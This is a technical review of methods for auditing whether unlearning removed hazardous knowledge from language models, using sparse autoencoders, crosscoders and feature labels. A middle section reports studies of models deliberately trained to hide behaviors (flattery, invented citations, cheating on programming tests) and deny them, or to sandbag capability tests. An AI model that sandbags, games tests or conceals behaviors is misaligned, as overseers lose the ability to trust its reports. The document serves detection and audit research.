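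An auditor can also check features unrelated to the topic. If features for recipes or French grammar become active on virology text, the dictionary no longer fits the model. In the invented example, the 3,700 unrelated features would make this obvious, but an auditor who looked only at the forget-associated features would miss it.

For RMU, the auditor can also remove the noise direction from the activations and encode them again. If the virus features come back, the noise had been masking them. Unlike the restoration tests on image models, this test adds no information about the target, but the auditor still needs the original model to estimate the direction.

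### Training a new SAE

If the old dictionary no longer fits, the auditor can train it further on the unlearned model's activations. Gupte and colleagues tested this kind of adaptation on copies of Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B that they had trained for five rounds on the models' own output. They trained control copies on an existing text dataset. The original SAEs fitted the self-trained models increasingly badly, but training the SAEs further mostly restored their reconstruction quality.

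The individual features did not recover as well. On Pythia-160M, classifiers that used only the few most informative features stayed worse than in the control, while those that used all the features recovered. The results on Gemma varied by layer and measure. Gupte and colleagues use a rotation to show how this can happen. If $W$ contains the dictionary's directions and $Q$ is a rotation, the new dictionary $WQ$ covers the same space and rebuilds activations equally well. But the strengths change from $z$ to $Q^\top z$, so one feature at strength 5 can become two features at strengths 3 and 4. After this change, a feature's old label may no longer apply, and comparing its strength before and after unlearning means little.

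The auditor can instead train a second SAE from scratch and match its features to the old ones. This takes a full training run, often on 500 million to a billion tokens, and the new features need new labels. Two separately trained dictionaries also often contain different features, even when they are trained on the same model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B that differed only in their random starting weights, and only 30% of the features were shared. Jang and colleagues avoided this problem when matching features because they used one dictionary for both models.

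Other SAEs share more features across training runs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, again changing only the starting weights. They counted a feature as found again if another SAE had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. The table compares TopK with two other types at a similar number of active features. ReLU with an L1 penalty is the basic design, which penalizes active features, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature.

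| SAE type | Variance explained | Features found again in at least 95% of runs | In at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

Training on ten times as much data helped, but about 8% of the TopK features still almost never reappeared in other runs. Gerasimov and colleagues found that these unstable features matter little for reconstruction and mostly respond to surface details such as word fragments. As a group, they span much the same space in every run, so comparing groups of features may be more reliable than matching them one by one.

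An audit of narrow knowledge depends on rare features, which are the least consistent from one SAE training run to another. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, matched the features of separately trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M and found an average similarity of about 0.80. The average was 0.96 for features that fired between 26,700 and 592,200 times per million tokens, but only 0.51 for features that fired fewer than 2.4 times per million. A feature for one laboratory technique could easily be in the rarest group.

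A missing match therefore doesn't show that unlearning removed a feature. The auditor needs a baseline, obtained by training two SAEs on the original model and measuring how often forget-associated features in one have a match in the other. Only a clearly lower match rate in the unlearned model would be evidence of removal. The baseline also requires another training run.

### One crosscoder for both models

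A crosscoder avoids matching because it trains one dictionary on both models at once. It reads the original and unlearned activations for the same token and produces one set of strengths $f_j$. Each feature has two directions, $d_j^O$ for rebuilding the original activation and $d_j^U$ for the unlearned one:

$$\hat{x}^O = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^O + b^O, \qquad \hat{x}^U = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^U + b^U.$$

Because the strengths are shared, the difference between the models has to show up in the directions. The usual score compares their lengths:

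$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^U \rVert - \lVert d_j^O \rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^U \rVert, \lVert d_j^O \rVert)}\right)$$

A value near 0.5 means that both models use the feature about equally, and a value near 0 means that only the original model uses it. In an unlearning audit, a value near 0 for a virus feature would look as if the knowledge had been removed.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found two ways this score can be wrong, one of which they call complete shrinkage. Suppose the virus signal has strength 4 in the original model's activation and 1 in the unlearned model's, and the training penalty is 2 for each unit of strength that the crosscoder rebuilds. For a signal $s$ and a rebuilt strength $a$, the loss is $(s-a)^2 + 2a$, which is lowest at $a = s - 1$. The crosscoder therefore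 rebuilds 3 units for the original model and 0 for the unlearned one, so the score is 0 even though a quarter of the signal remains.

The other error, latent decoupling, happens when the crosscoder uses different features for the same concept in each model. A virus feature then seems to belong only to the original model, even though the unlearned model represents viruses with another feature or a combination of several. Minder and colleagues found pairs of features that pointed in exactly the same direction, even though each was marked as exclusive to a different model.

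Their correction, latent scaling, goes back to the actual activations. In an unlearning audit, it would ask how much of a supposedly original-only feature the unlearned model still needs:

$$\beta_j^U = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^O - h^U(x_i) \rVert^2$$

Here $h^U(x_i)$ is the unlearned model's activation on text $x_i$. The auditor computes $\beta_j^O$ the same way from the original model's activations, then divides $\beta_j^U$ by $\beta_j^O$. In the shrinkage example, the rebuilt signal of 3 must be multiplied by 4/3 to match the original activation and by 1/3 to match the unlearned one. The ratio is 1/4, which is the correct persistence. The auditor can test for shrinkage by running the same calculation on the residual, and for decoupling by running it on the reconstruction.

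Minder and colleagues tried this on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. A crosscoder with the usual L1 penalty marked 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, but most of them failed the test. With BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest features across a batch of text and doesn't penalize length directly, most of the features marked as exclusive passed. BatchTopK is therefore the better choice for an audit. However, the study mainly covered features that training had added, and it left features exclusive to the base model, the group that matters for unlearning, largely unexplored.

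Ordinary crosscoders also tend to make features shared, because a shared feature helps to rebuild both models. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, counter this by reserving some features for each model. In tests on artificial data with known concepts, their version found more of the concepts exclusive to one model, but it usually also mislabeled more features as exclusive. They consider this a good tradeoff for safety work, where missing a dangerous difference is worse than a false alarm. In an unlearning audit, the mislabeling is the more dangerous error, because wrongly marking a virus feature as exclusive to the original model would suggest that the knowledge is gone.

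Virus features fire on the same text as the noise RMU introduces, so a crosscoder may use them to reconstruct that noise. The unlearned model's direction for "viruses" would then be long but point towards noise, and anyone relying on the length score would wrongly conclude that the feature had survived. Checking whether $d_j^O$ and $d_j^U$ point the same way would reveal the error. Such a narrow change is also hard for a crosscoder to learn from general text. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) proposes a variant for narrow fine-tuning.

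### MNEME: crosscoders on RMU models

In *Reviving Your MNEME*, Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on original and RMU-unlearned models. They use their method, MNEME, to look for side effects, such as a loss of chemistry knowledge after unlearning hazardous biology. They applied it to Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3 8B and Zephyr-7B after RMU had lowered the WMDP score to about 30%.

For each pair of models, the researchers trained a BatchTopK crosscoder at layer 14 on about 200 million tokens of general text. The dictionaries had roughly 100,000 to 120,000 features. A language model then labeled the features, and the researchers matched the resulting categories to MMLU subjects to predict on which subjects performance had dropped.

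As the amount of forgetting rose, for example from 10% to 50%, the crosscoder's directions tended to be shorter. Kassem and colleagues take this as a sign that unlearning gradually suppressed or removed features of the original model. The change in length alone doesn't show whether features were suppressed or removed. It also describes the dictionary as a whole, so it doesn't show what happened to knowledge of hazardous biology.

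MNEME flagged 96% of the MMLU subjects that got worse in the smaller Llama model and 92% in the larger one. For Zephyr-7B, the figure is 98% in the paper's text but 88% in its chart. Random guessing found 47%, and GPT-4o, guessing from the topic alone, found between 41% and 47%. These scores count only correct flags, so a method that flagged every subject would score 100%. Kassem and colleagues don't report false alarms for this experiment.

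MNEME measures collateral damage, not leftover knowledge. It would give the same predictions for a model that had lost all its hazardous biology knowledge and for one in which that knowledge was merely hidden, if the damage to other subjects was the same. The general training text may also include too little hazardous material for the crosscoder to learn detailed features for it. To look for leftover knowledge with the same crosscoder, an auditor would have to add forget-set text to the training text and test the relevant features with latent scaling.

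### A reference dictionary for many models

A crosscoder must be retrained for every new pair of models, which takes a lot of compute if a developer wants to compare ten unlearned versions. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) train a single dictionary on four reference models and keep it fixed. To add a new model, they fit only a linear map from the dictionary's feature strengths to the new model's activations. They then train a smaller second dictionary on the part of those activations that the map doesn't reconstruct.

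The shared dictionary fits fairly loosely. It left 31% to 53% of the variance unexplained in the reference models, and 59% and 73% in two new models, a Mistral and a Qwen. The second dictionary did well at finding additions. Wu and Che trained small changes into the two new models, one of which made them promote a fictional dessert brand. In all six runs, the feature for the planted behavior ranked first in the second dictionary. On Mistral, it ranked 12th in a new ordinary SAE and 9th in a crosscoder.

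Wu and Che did not test unlearning, which is a different problem because the auditor is looking for something missing. The feature strengths come from the reference models, so a virus feature would stay active on virus text even if the unlearned model had lost that knowledge. The loss could appear only in the linear map, as a shorter or different direction for that feature, and only if the text used to fit the map covers the topic. Adding each new model takes little compute, but the auditor also has to run all the reference models, and training the shared dictionary takes a lot of compute at the start.

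### Models with public dictionaries

An auditor can use a public dictionary instead of training one for the original model. Public dictionaries exist for GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 (Gemma Scope), Llama 3.1 8B (Llama Scope) and every size of Gemma 3 from 270 million to 27 billion parameters (Gemma Scope 2). For Gemma 3 1B, Chopra used public dictionaries of 16,384, 65,536 and 262,144 features and took the feature labels from the website Neuronpedia.

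These dictionaries were trained on the original models, so they need the same checks of fit after unlearning. A public dictionary may also fit imperfectly before any unlearning, since one public SAE misses 27% of the variance in the intact Gemma 2 2B. For a model such as Zephyr-7B, which was used in much of the RMU work, an auditor may have to train a dictionary first, as Kassem and colleagues did with their crosscoder.

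## Can the labels on features be trusted?

Public dictionaries often include a label for every feature. A label is a reasonable clue to what a feature responds to, but it is usually based on a few dozen short excerpts, and it can describe those excerpts accurately and still mislead an auditor. It would therefore be risky to search the labels for "virus" and measure whichever features match.

### How labels are made and scored

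A language model usually writes each label from some of the text excerpts that activate the feature most strongly. The samples are small. *Group-SAE* (2024), for example, used 20 excerpts per feature, each 32 tokens long. The feature fired on ten of them, and the other ten were random.

A language model then scores the label on other text, usually in one of three ways.

- Simulation. The scorer predicts the feature's strength on every token, and the score is the correlation with the actual strengths. Cunningham and colleagues used this test.
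- Detection. The scorer reads a whole excerpt and judges whether the feature fires anywhere in it.
- Fuzzing. The scorer sees an excerpt with some tokens highlighted and judges whether those tokens fit the label.

The score for detection and fuzzing is usually balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of excerpts with the feature that the scorer accepts and the share of excerpts without it that the scorer rejects. Guessing gives 50%. A label that is much too broad can still score highly. Suppose a feature fires on one excerpt in 1,000, and the scorer is right 90% of the time both on excerpts where it fires and on excerpts where it doesn't. Among 100,000 random excerpts, the scorer would accept 90 of the 100 on which the feature fires, but also about 9,990 on which it doesn't. A label like "medicine" could get such a score for a feature that responds only to viruses.

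A scorer can pass some tests without reading the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing results that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 features of GPT-2 small. The site cuts most excerpts so that the feature's strongest activation falls on the middle token. A rule that answers yes whenever the middle token is highlighted reaches a balanced accuracy of 97.9%, while the language models that read the labels reached 83.8%. Neuronpedia doesn't store the highlights, so Chen reconstructed them, but the rule still gets 88.0% if the highlights on the negative excerpts are random. The language models rarely followed this shortcut in the few cases that could reveal it. Still, their 83.8% is hard to interpret when a rule that ignores the label does better.

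Chen also cut new excerpts at random places, which removes the shortcut. On 49 features, a commercial scoring model's predictions correlated with the actual strengths at 0.33 when it read the right labels and at 0.01 when the labels were shuffled. Labels therefore contain information about the features. But a correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about 11% of the variation in strength, so a feature may respond to much that its label doesn't mention.

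### Strong examples can mislead

Much of that variation goes unexplained at weak activations. For example, a feature might fire at strength 10 on words about viruses and 0.5 on all other medical prose. Its strongest examples would all be about viruses, so the language model would label it "virology".

Suppose the forget set has 10,000 tokens, 500 about viruses and 9,500 of other medical prose, and unlearning completely removes the feature's special response to viruses.

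| | Tokens about viruses | Other medical prose | Average strength | Share of tokens on which it fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10 | 0.5 | 0.975 | 100% |
| Unlearned model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% |

An auditor who trusts the label would report that about half of the "virology" feature survived, or all of it if they only counted how often it fires. Either report would wrongly suggest that the model retained the knowledge, because the surviving activity is a faint response to medical writing. Subtracting the feature's strength on matched medical text that doesn't mention viruses would correct the error, as in SAE-Audit's paired prompts.

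*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) measured how accurate feature labels are at different activation strengths, for both SAEs and transcoders. Transcoders learn to predict a model component's output from its input. At weak activations, labels for transcoder features stayed more accurate than labels for SAE features, which suggests that SAE features more often respond weakly to inputs unrelated to their main meaning.

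A stricter procedure also gives the language model examples that activate the feature only weakly. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* gave the model up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the activation range. The researchers took the test excerpts from different articles and added hard negatives, excerpts where the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction fires. Two language models from different developers each wrote labels and scored the other's. Hard negatives matter most for an audit of hazardous biology, because the auditor needs to know whether the feature separates virology from the rest of medicine, and almost any label can separate virology from unrelated text such as recipes.

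### One topic, many features

A dictionary may have no single feature for a topic. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied features for the first letter of a word, which is easy to check. In one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, they found two features for words that start with L, one for the capital letter and one for the lowercase letter. This is called feature splitting, and it happens more in larger dictionaries, where one feature for mathematics may become separate features for algebra, geometry and so on.

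Both L features have sensible labels, so splitting a concept across features does no harm if the auditor finds them all. But an auditor who stops at the first good match will miss knowledge. An auditor searching for "virus" might find a feature for viral infections and overlook others for cell culture or protein structure. If unlearning had weakened only the first feature, the auditor would then wrongly report that the knowledge was removed.

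To count the pieces, Chanin and colleagues train a classifier on the most useful feature, then on the best two, and so on. If adding a feature raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, they count it as another piece. An auditor could do the same with forget-set and retain-set passages, adding features until the score levels off, without using the features' labels.

### When a narrower feature takes over

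Absorption is harder to notice. The same researchers found a feature that seemed to stand for "starts with S" and detected such words with an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most of them but not on "short". A different feature fired on "short" in its various spellings instead.

Chanin and colleagues checked that the "short" feature carried the information about the first letter. Its direction aligned only about a fifth as closely with the direction for S as the main feature's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching it off affected the model's spelling of "short" far more than switching off any other feature did. After they removed the part of its direction that pointed towards S, switching it off had little effect.

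The cause is the training objective, which penalizes active features. Suppose $w_1$ is the direction for "starts with S" and $w_2$ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation on the word "short" is $w_1 + w_2$. A dictionary with one feature for each direction activates both at strength 1, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. A dictionary with a single feature along $w_1 + w_2$ activates it at strength $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, so training pushes toward the one with the smaller penalty. This can happen whenever one concept occurs only together with a more general one, as smallpox does with viruses.

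In an audit, absorption can cause errors in both directions. In an invented example, a model's activations have two entries, one for viruses in general and one for smallpox. The model's dictionary has absorbed smallpox, so the strength of the "viruses" feature is the virus entry minus the smallpox entry, and the strength of the "smallpox" feature is the smallpox entry.

| Text and model | Activation | "viruses" | "smallpox" |
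|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza, original model | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Smallpox, original model | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Smallpox, model that has lost the smallpox entry | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |

Before unlearning, the "viruses" feature is off for smallpox text, so an auditor who reads only that feature will miss smallpox knowledge even in a model that still has all of it. If unlearning then removes what is specific to smallpox, the feature switches on for smallpox text, and the auditor could report that knowledge as present when the model has lost it.

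Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. They measure it as a share of the words whose first letter a linear probe gets right. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), which reviews this work, puts the highest average rates at about 35%, with more absorption in larger and sparser dictionaries. The true rates are probably higher, because a case counts only if the main features don't activate at all and one other feature clearly dominates. First letters are also an unusual property, and nobody seems to have measured how often absorption affects features for hazardous knowledge.

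The choice of dictionary affects which error is more likely. Among the public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, those with few active features per token tended to have first-letter features that were usually right when they fired but missed many cases. First-letter features in dictionaries with many active features per token tended to miss fewer cases but fire wrongly more often. By the same logic, an audit is more likely to miss knowledge if it uses a very sparse dictionary, and more likely to report knowledge the model doesn't have if it uses a less sparse one.

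### Labels for models that know nothing

A good label doesn't show that the model has learned anything. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap et al., 2025) found that feature labels also score well on the usual metrics in transformers with random weights, which have had no training and hold no knowledge.

Even an untrained model turns each token into its own vector and passes some of that vector on to later layers. An SAE trained on such a model can therefore learn a feature that fires on the word "virus", and a language model shown examples of text where the feature fires will write an accurate label. That label describes the text that goes into the model, but may not describe anything the model computes from it.

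A feature with a high-scoring label may keep firing after unlearning only because the word it responds to is still in the text, so an audit that relies on the label may falsely report retained knowledge. A useful control is to train an SAE on a randomly initialized copy of the model and label its features in the same way. If these labels score as well as the ones in the audit, the scores are not evidence of learned knowledge.

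### Labeled features in use

Three recent studies used labeled features to investigate language models that conceal something. None involved unlearning, but the problem is similar, and the results were mostly discouraging.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied Chinese models trained to avoid or misrepresent topics like the Tiananmen Square protests. These models are a good test because they demonstrably have the knowledge. Over ten answers to each question, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking revealed 26% of the relevant facts. After the researchers trained it to be honest about unrelated topics, it revealed 73%.

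Casademunt and colleagues also wanted to know whether the labels of active features would reveal facts about the censored subjects. If a feature fires on passages about Tiananmen Square, the language model that labels it will read those passages and may put facts from them into the label. The auditor could then find facts in the label that the censored model doesn't know. To prevent this, they took their examples from 10 million tokens of general text and left out every passage that contained keywords related to the censored subjects. For each question, they then looked for features that fired more strongly than usual and were rare in ordinary text.

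A few features did seem to add something. On a question about how Falun Gong practitioners organize protests abroad, a feature for distributing leaflets fired, and practitioners do often hand out leaflets. But most features were closely tied to the words that activated them. The researchers found no evidence that SAEs were effective at bringing out the hidden facts. Other methods had shown that the facts were there, so an audit that relied on these labels would have missed them. The filter may be partly responsible, since it would have left few or no suitable examples for labeling a feature specific to a censored event. An unlearning audit faces the same tradeoff if it labels features with text from the forget set.

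*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested labels on a larger scale. The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user or inventing citations, and to deny it. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each of several tools and made ten guesses about the behavior. One tool gave the agent the labels of the features that were most active on 50 prompts. The raw lists were too long and noisy to use, so another language model first removed labels about grammar and formatting, then discarded tokens whose active features had no common theme.

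Overall, the labels helped very little. In the best case, they drew the agent's attention to AI governance in a model that had learned to argue against AI regulation, and the agent identified the behavior in 8 of 16 runs instead of 1. Two tools that work by prompting the model reached 15 of 16. Even a clearly relevant label did not always lead the agent to the right conclusion. Another model had learned to cheat on programming tasks by writing code that only passes the given tests, and one of its labels mentioned input and output formats in competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about coding and didn't find the behavior.

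The third study shows how easily people can read too much into a label. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) examined models trained to underperform on capability tests. In one of these models, Cedar, they found a feature labeled "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information". It looked like a sign of deliberate errors, and compared with the original model, it was more active on the tests than on ordinary chat prompts. However, this difference appeared only after they corrected for the feature's lower activity in Cedar on the chat prompts. The feature's strength was also only weakly related to how much Cedar underperformed.

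The original Llama 3.3 70B, which had no such training, also looked suspicious. Its strongest feature on the tests had a label about explaining why it can't fulfill an unethical request, although the model never openly refused one. An auditor without a comparison model could have taken this as evidence of hidden abilities. In Cedar, a feature labeled "Indonesian and Malay language grammatical particles" was among the ten strongest on 81 of 100 ordinary chat prompts, but it wasn't in the original model's list of most frequent features. The label may have been wrong from the start, or further training may have changed what activates the feature. Taylor and colleagues already knew which models were underperforming when they did this analysis, and they still disagreed about whether the analysis would have helped.

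### Choosing features by label or by statistics

*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* suppressed hazardous knowledge in Gemma 2 2B by clamping features, which means fixing their strength at a chosen value while the model runs. To detect hazardous text, the researchers chose features by how often each one fired on the forget and retain sets, without using the labels.

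Most of the ten features chosen in this way had plausible labels, such as viral RNA, viral infections and the spread of disease. One was labelled "terms related to cybersecurity threats and vulnerabilities", although all the text was about biology. The feature may respond to words like "virus" and "threat" in either sense, in which case the label is too narrow. An auditor searching the labels for biology would have missed this feature, while one searching for cybersecurity would have included it and might have mistaken a response to biology for a response to hacking.

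One version of the method responds to a detection by fixing the strength of one other feature at −500. The researchers chose this feature because its automatically generated label concerned refusal.

| Method | WMDP biology | Four unrelated MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| Clamping five features chosen by frequency | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| Clamping the "refusal" feature when any of ten features fires | 27.2% | 53.5% |

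The "refusal" version lowers the biology score the most, but this isn't evidence that the label is right. If the feature did stand for refusal, clamping it to a large negative value should make refusals less likely. Gemma 2 2B is also a base model, so it hasn't been trained to refuse requests. When the researchers attacked this version with adversarial prompts, it produced gibberish, so the clamp may lower the score simply by disrupting the model. They don't report clamping an arbitrary feature instead, which would have tested this.

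Statistics are a better way than labels to choose features for an audit, because a feature's persistence score is equally valid whether its label is right, wrong or missing. The label matters only when the auditor wants to describe what has persisted.

Reading the labels can also reveal problems that don't show up in the statistics. Two of the ten labels mention the coronavirus pandemic, one of them in connection with mental health, and a third concerns health and safety regulations in public spaces. None mentions a laboratory technique. Features like these may distinguish the forget set from the retain set well because the forget set has more text about epidemics, but they are a poor measure of whether a model knows how to grow a virus. An auditor who saw these labels could choose a retain set with more text about epidemics.

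### What an auditor should report

Readers of an audit need enough information to judge the labels for themselves. A few checks would cover most of the problems above.

- The selection rule, and whether the auditor saw any labels before applying it.
- The source of the examples behind each label, and whether they overlap with the forget set.
- Each label's score on separate text, at weak as well as strong activations and with hard negatives. Chen recommends giving the score alongside the best result from a rule that ignores the label, and checking that shuffled labels do no better than that rule.
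- Coverage, meaning the share of forget-set passages on which at least one of the chosen features fires. A low share is a warning of splitting or absorption.
- Examples of where the features still fire after unlearning.

Published audits rarely include examples of the text that activates a feature in the unlearned model, though collecting them takes little extra work because the auditor has already run that model. If a feature labeled "virology" now fires mostly on recipes, its remaining activity is no evidence that the model still holds knowledge of virology.

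## Does an active feature mean the knowledge is still there, and a silent one that it is gone?

Neither conclusion follows from the feature's activation alone. A feature can stay active because the model still recognizes what a text is about, even if it can no longer answer questions on the subject. A feature can also go silent while the knowledge remains in some other form. Both can happen even when the dictionary fits the unlearned model and the feature labels are accurate.

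### Recognizing a subject without knowing the answers

Suppose we ask two models in which year the last natural case of smallpox occurred, and only the first has learned that it was 1977. Both recognize that the text is about smallpox and asks for a year, and the second lacks only the connection to 1977. A smallpox feature can be equally active in both models, so its activity doesn't show whether that connection exists.

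*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* describes a feature at layer 9 of the chat version of Gemma 2B that responds to text about evolution, mutation and natural selection. Its highest activation was 10.88 on the WMDP biology material and only 2.6 on ordinary web text, so it looks like a good choice for an audit. On a question about antibiotic resistance in captive bats, it fires mainly on option A, the correct answer. Option A is also the only option that mentions selective pressure, so the feature would probably fire there even in a model that knew nothing about bats. An auditor could easily mistake this activation for a sign that the model knows the answer.

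Open questions avoid part of this problem because the text doesn't contain the answer. If a feature for the year 1977 became active at the end of the smallpox question, before the model had written anything, that would be much better evidence of knowledge than an active smallpox feature.

Test scores are also an imperfect measure of knowledge. The longest option is correct in 42% of the WMDP biology questions, and options such as "All of the above" are usually correct when they appear. The same Gemma model answered 172 questions correctly in all 24 orders of the options, and for 39 of these it still chose the correct option in every order when the researchers left out the question. A model that still answers such a question correctly after unlearning may have kept no knowledge of biology, even if its virus features are active.

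### Comparing with a model that never learned the material

An auditor therefore needs to know how active the feature would be in a model that never learned the material. If $z^{\text{orig}}$, $z^{\text{unl}}$ and $z^{\text{never}}$ are a feature's average strengths in the original model, the unlearned model and a model trained without the material, the share of the learned response that remains is

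$$\frac{z^{\text{unl}} - z^{\text{never}}}{z^{\text{orig}} - z^{\text{never}}}.$$

As an invented example, a feature has a strength of 5 in the original model, 4.2 after unlearning, and 4 in a model trained without the material. Ordinary persistence is 4.2/5, or 84%. But training on the material added only 1 to the strength, and 0.2 of that remains, so 20% of the learned response is left. If unlearning had pushed the strength to zero, the model would have lost some ability to recognize the subject that a model trained without the material still has.

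Retraining can supply this baseline, but a retrained model's directions may not match the original dictionary. In their study of image classifiers, Dolgova and colleagues therefore compare responses instead of directions. They run all the models on the same pictures and compute the principal components (the directions of greatest variation) of each model's last-layer activations. Each component gives one response per picture. They treat components from two models as the same feature if their responses are strongly correlated, even if the components point in different directions. Because features vary between training runs, they use 20 models for each condition and group similar components.

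They then measure how many of the retrained models' features are missing from the unlearned ones. For each retrained feature $t$, let $w_t$ be its strength and $\rho_t$ its best correlation with any component of the unlearned models. With $\gamma$ as the correlation that counts as a full match, the score is

$$d_t = \sqrt{1 - \min(1,\ \rho_t/\gamma)^2}, \qquad D = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_t (w_t d_t)^2}{\sum_t w_t^2}}.$$

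Suppose the retrained models have two features with strengths 3 and 4. The unlearned models match the first fully, and their best correlation with the second is 60% of $\gamma$. Then $d_t$ is 0 for the first and 0.8 for the second, and $D$ is 3.2/5 = 0.64. Swapping the two groups of models measures how much the unlearned models have that the retrained ones lack.

### Retraining can add features

In the main experiment, Dolgova and colleagues trained a small vision transformer on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes that form 20 groups. They then retrained without one class from each group, which removed a fifth of the training data. Some of the original features disappeared, and about as much of the retrained models' feature content was new.

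The researchers also prove that deleting even a tiny share of the data can have this effect. In their example, each input contains a simple clue that always gives the right label, along with two numbers that are each positive or negative. The product of the two numbers has the same sign as the label in the retain set and the opposite sign in the forget set. The forget set is a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data, but its numbers are larger, so the two sets' opposite effects on training cancel exactly. A model trained on all the data learns only the simple clue. Without the forget set, the product reliably predicts the label, and a retrained model depends on it almost entirely. To match retraining, an unlearned model would have to learn a feature that the original never had.

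Common unlearning methods may not reach the same balance between features as retraining. In the same example, when the model is trained on random labels for the forget set, the ratio of the simple clue's strength to the product's tends towards $(1-\varepsilon)/(2\varepsilon)$. If the forget set is 1% of the data, this limit is 49.5, whereas under retraining the ratio falls towards zero. Gradient ascent eventually reaches the same balance as retraining, but it can take almost as long.

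In the experiments with eight unlearning methods, the usual scores gave little information about features. The table shows five of these methods. The last two columns come from a separate test, in which the researchers kept each model's features fixed and trained a new output layer to recognize 102 kinds of flowers.

| Method | Accuracy on forgotten classes | Retrained features missing on flower pictures ($D$) | Accuracy on flowers |
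|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.0% | 0.000 | 90.3% |
| Influence unlearning (subtracts the estimated effect of the deleted pictures) | 100.0% | 0.050 | 89.7% |
| Representation unlearning (trains on the activations themselves) | 2.8% | 0.079 | 85.6% |
| SalUn | 0.9% | 0.134 | 80.4% |
| NegGrad+ (gradient ascent plus training on the retain set) | 0.0% | 0.144 | 84.4% |
| Random labels | 0.4% | 0.160 | 75.5% |

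Unlearning with random labels nearly matches retraining on the forgotten classes but loses 15 percentage points on flowers. Dolgova and colleagues attribute such losses to missing features that retraining would have kept or learned, and restoring those features recovered most of the loss for SalUn. An auditor who treated zero feature activity as the ideal would give a better score to a model with this kind of damage.

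On flowers, influence unlearning is closest to retraining because it hardly changed the model. It forgot nothing, and its features on pictures of the classes it was meant to forget stay close to the original model's. Representation unlearning comes closest to retraining on the three standard accuracy measures, but its features on the classes to be forgotten are the furthest from the retrained model's. None of the eight methods came close to the retrained model's features on those pictures.

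Features can also stay fully active while the model's output shows no sign of the knowledge. Dolgova and colleagues gave the influence-unlearning models a new output layer trained only on the retained classes and left everything below it unchanged. Accuracy on the forgotten classes fell from 100% to zero.

Such hidden differences matter once someone trains the model further. Suppose two models give the same outputs and someone trains their output layers for one small step on picture $i$. In each model, the output for picture $j$ then shifts in proportion to

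$$\phi(x_i) \cdot \phi(x_j),$$

the dot product of the two pictures' last-layer activations. If the product is 0 in the retrained model and 0.8 in the unlearned one, training on one forgotten picture changes the answer to the other only in the unlearned model. Dolgova and colleagues tested a longer version of this by training new output layers on the retain set and half of the forgotten pictures. Apart from the models that had barely changed, those with features further from the retrained ones also behaved less like them afterward. Some recognized the forgotten classes better than the retrained models did, and others worse.

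These features come from principal components of one layer, so the results don't show how SAE features would behave. The main experiment also started from a model pretrained on ImageNet-21K, so even the retrained models had probably been trained on similar pictures. But the overall pattern was similar in another network trained on CIFAR-100 from scratch. Most unlearned models in a test on pictures of house numbers, again without pretraining, kept features close to the original ones.

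### Switching a feature off can change nothing

The bat question also tests whether a silent feature means the knowledge is gone. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* reports that with the evolution feature set to zero, the model still gave the correct answer, A, a probability above 99%. The answer began to change only at feature values between −10 and −15. At around −18 to −20, the model gave the wrong answer, C, a probability above 99%.

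A negative value does more than switch the feature off. If a feature has strength $z$ and direction $d$, setting it to $-c$ changes the activation $h$ to

$$h' = h - (z + c)\,d.$$

With $z = 3$, setting the feature to zero subtracts three times its direction, while setting it to −20 subtracts 23 times. An SAE feature never has a negative strength in normal use, so setting it to −20 adds an artificial push in the opposite direction. The change in the answer could come from this push rather than from losing what the feature normally represents.

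The researchers report mixed evidence on this. In Gemma 2 2B, replacing the chosen features' directions with random ones made the suppression much less effective, so the specific directions mattered. In the older Gemma 2B, the model used for the bat question, random directions worked about as well. But clamping individual features picked at random from those active on the bat question either had no effect or did a lot of damage elsewhere.

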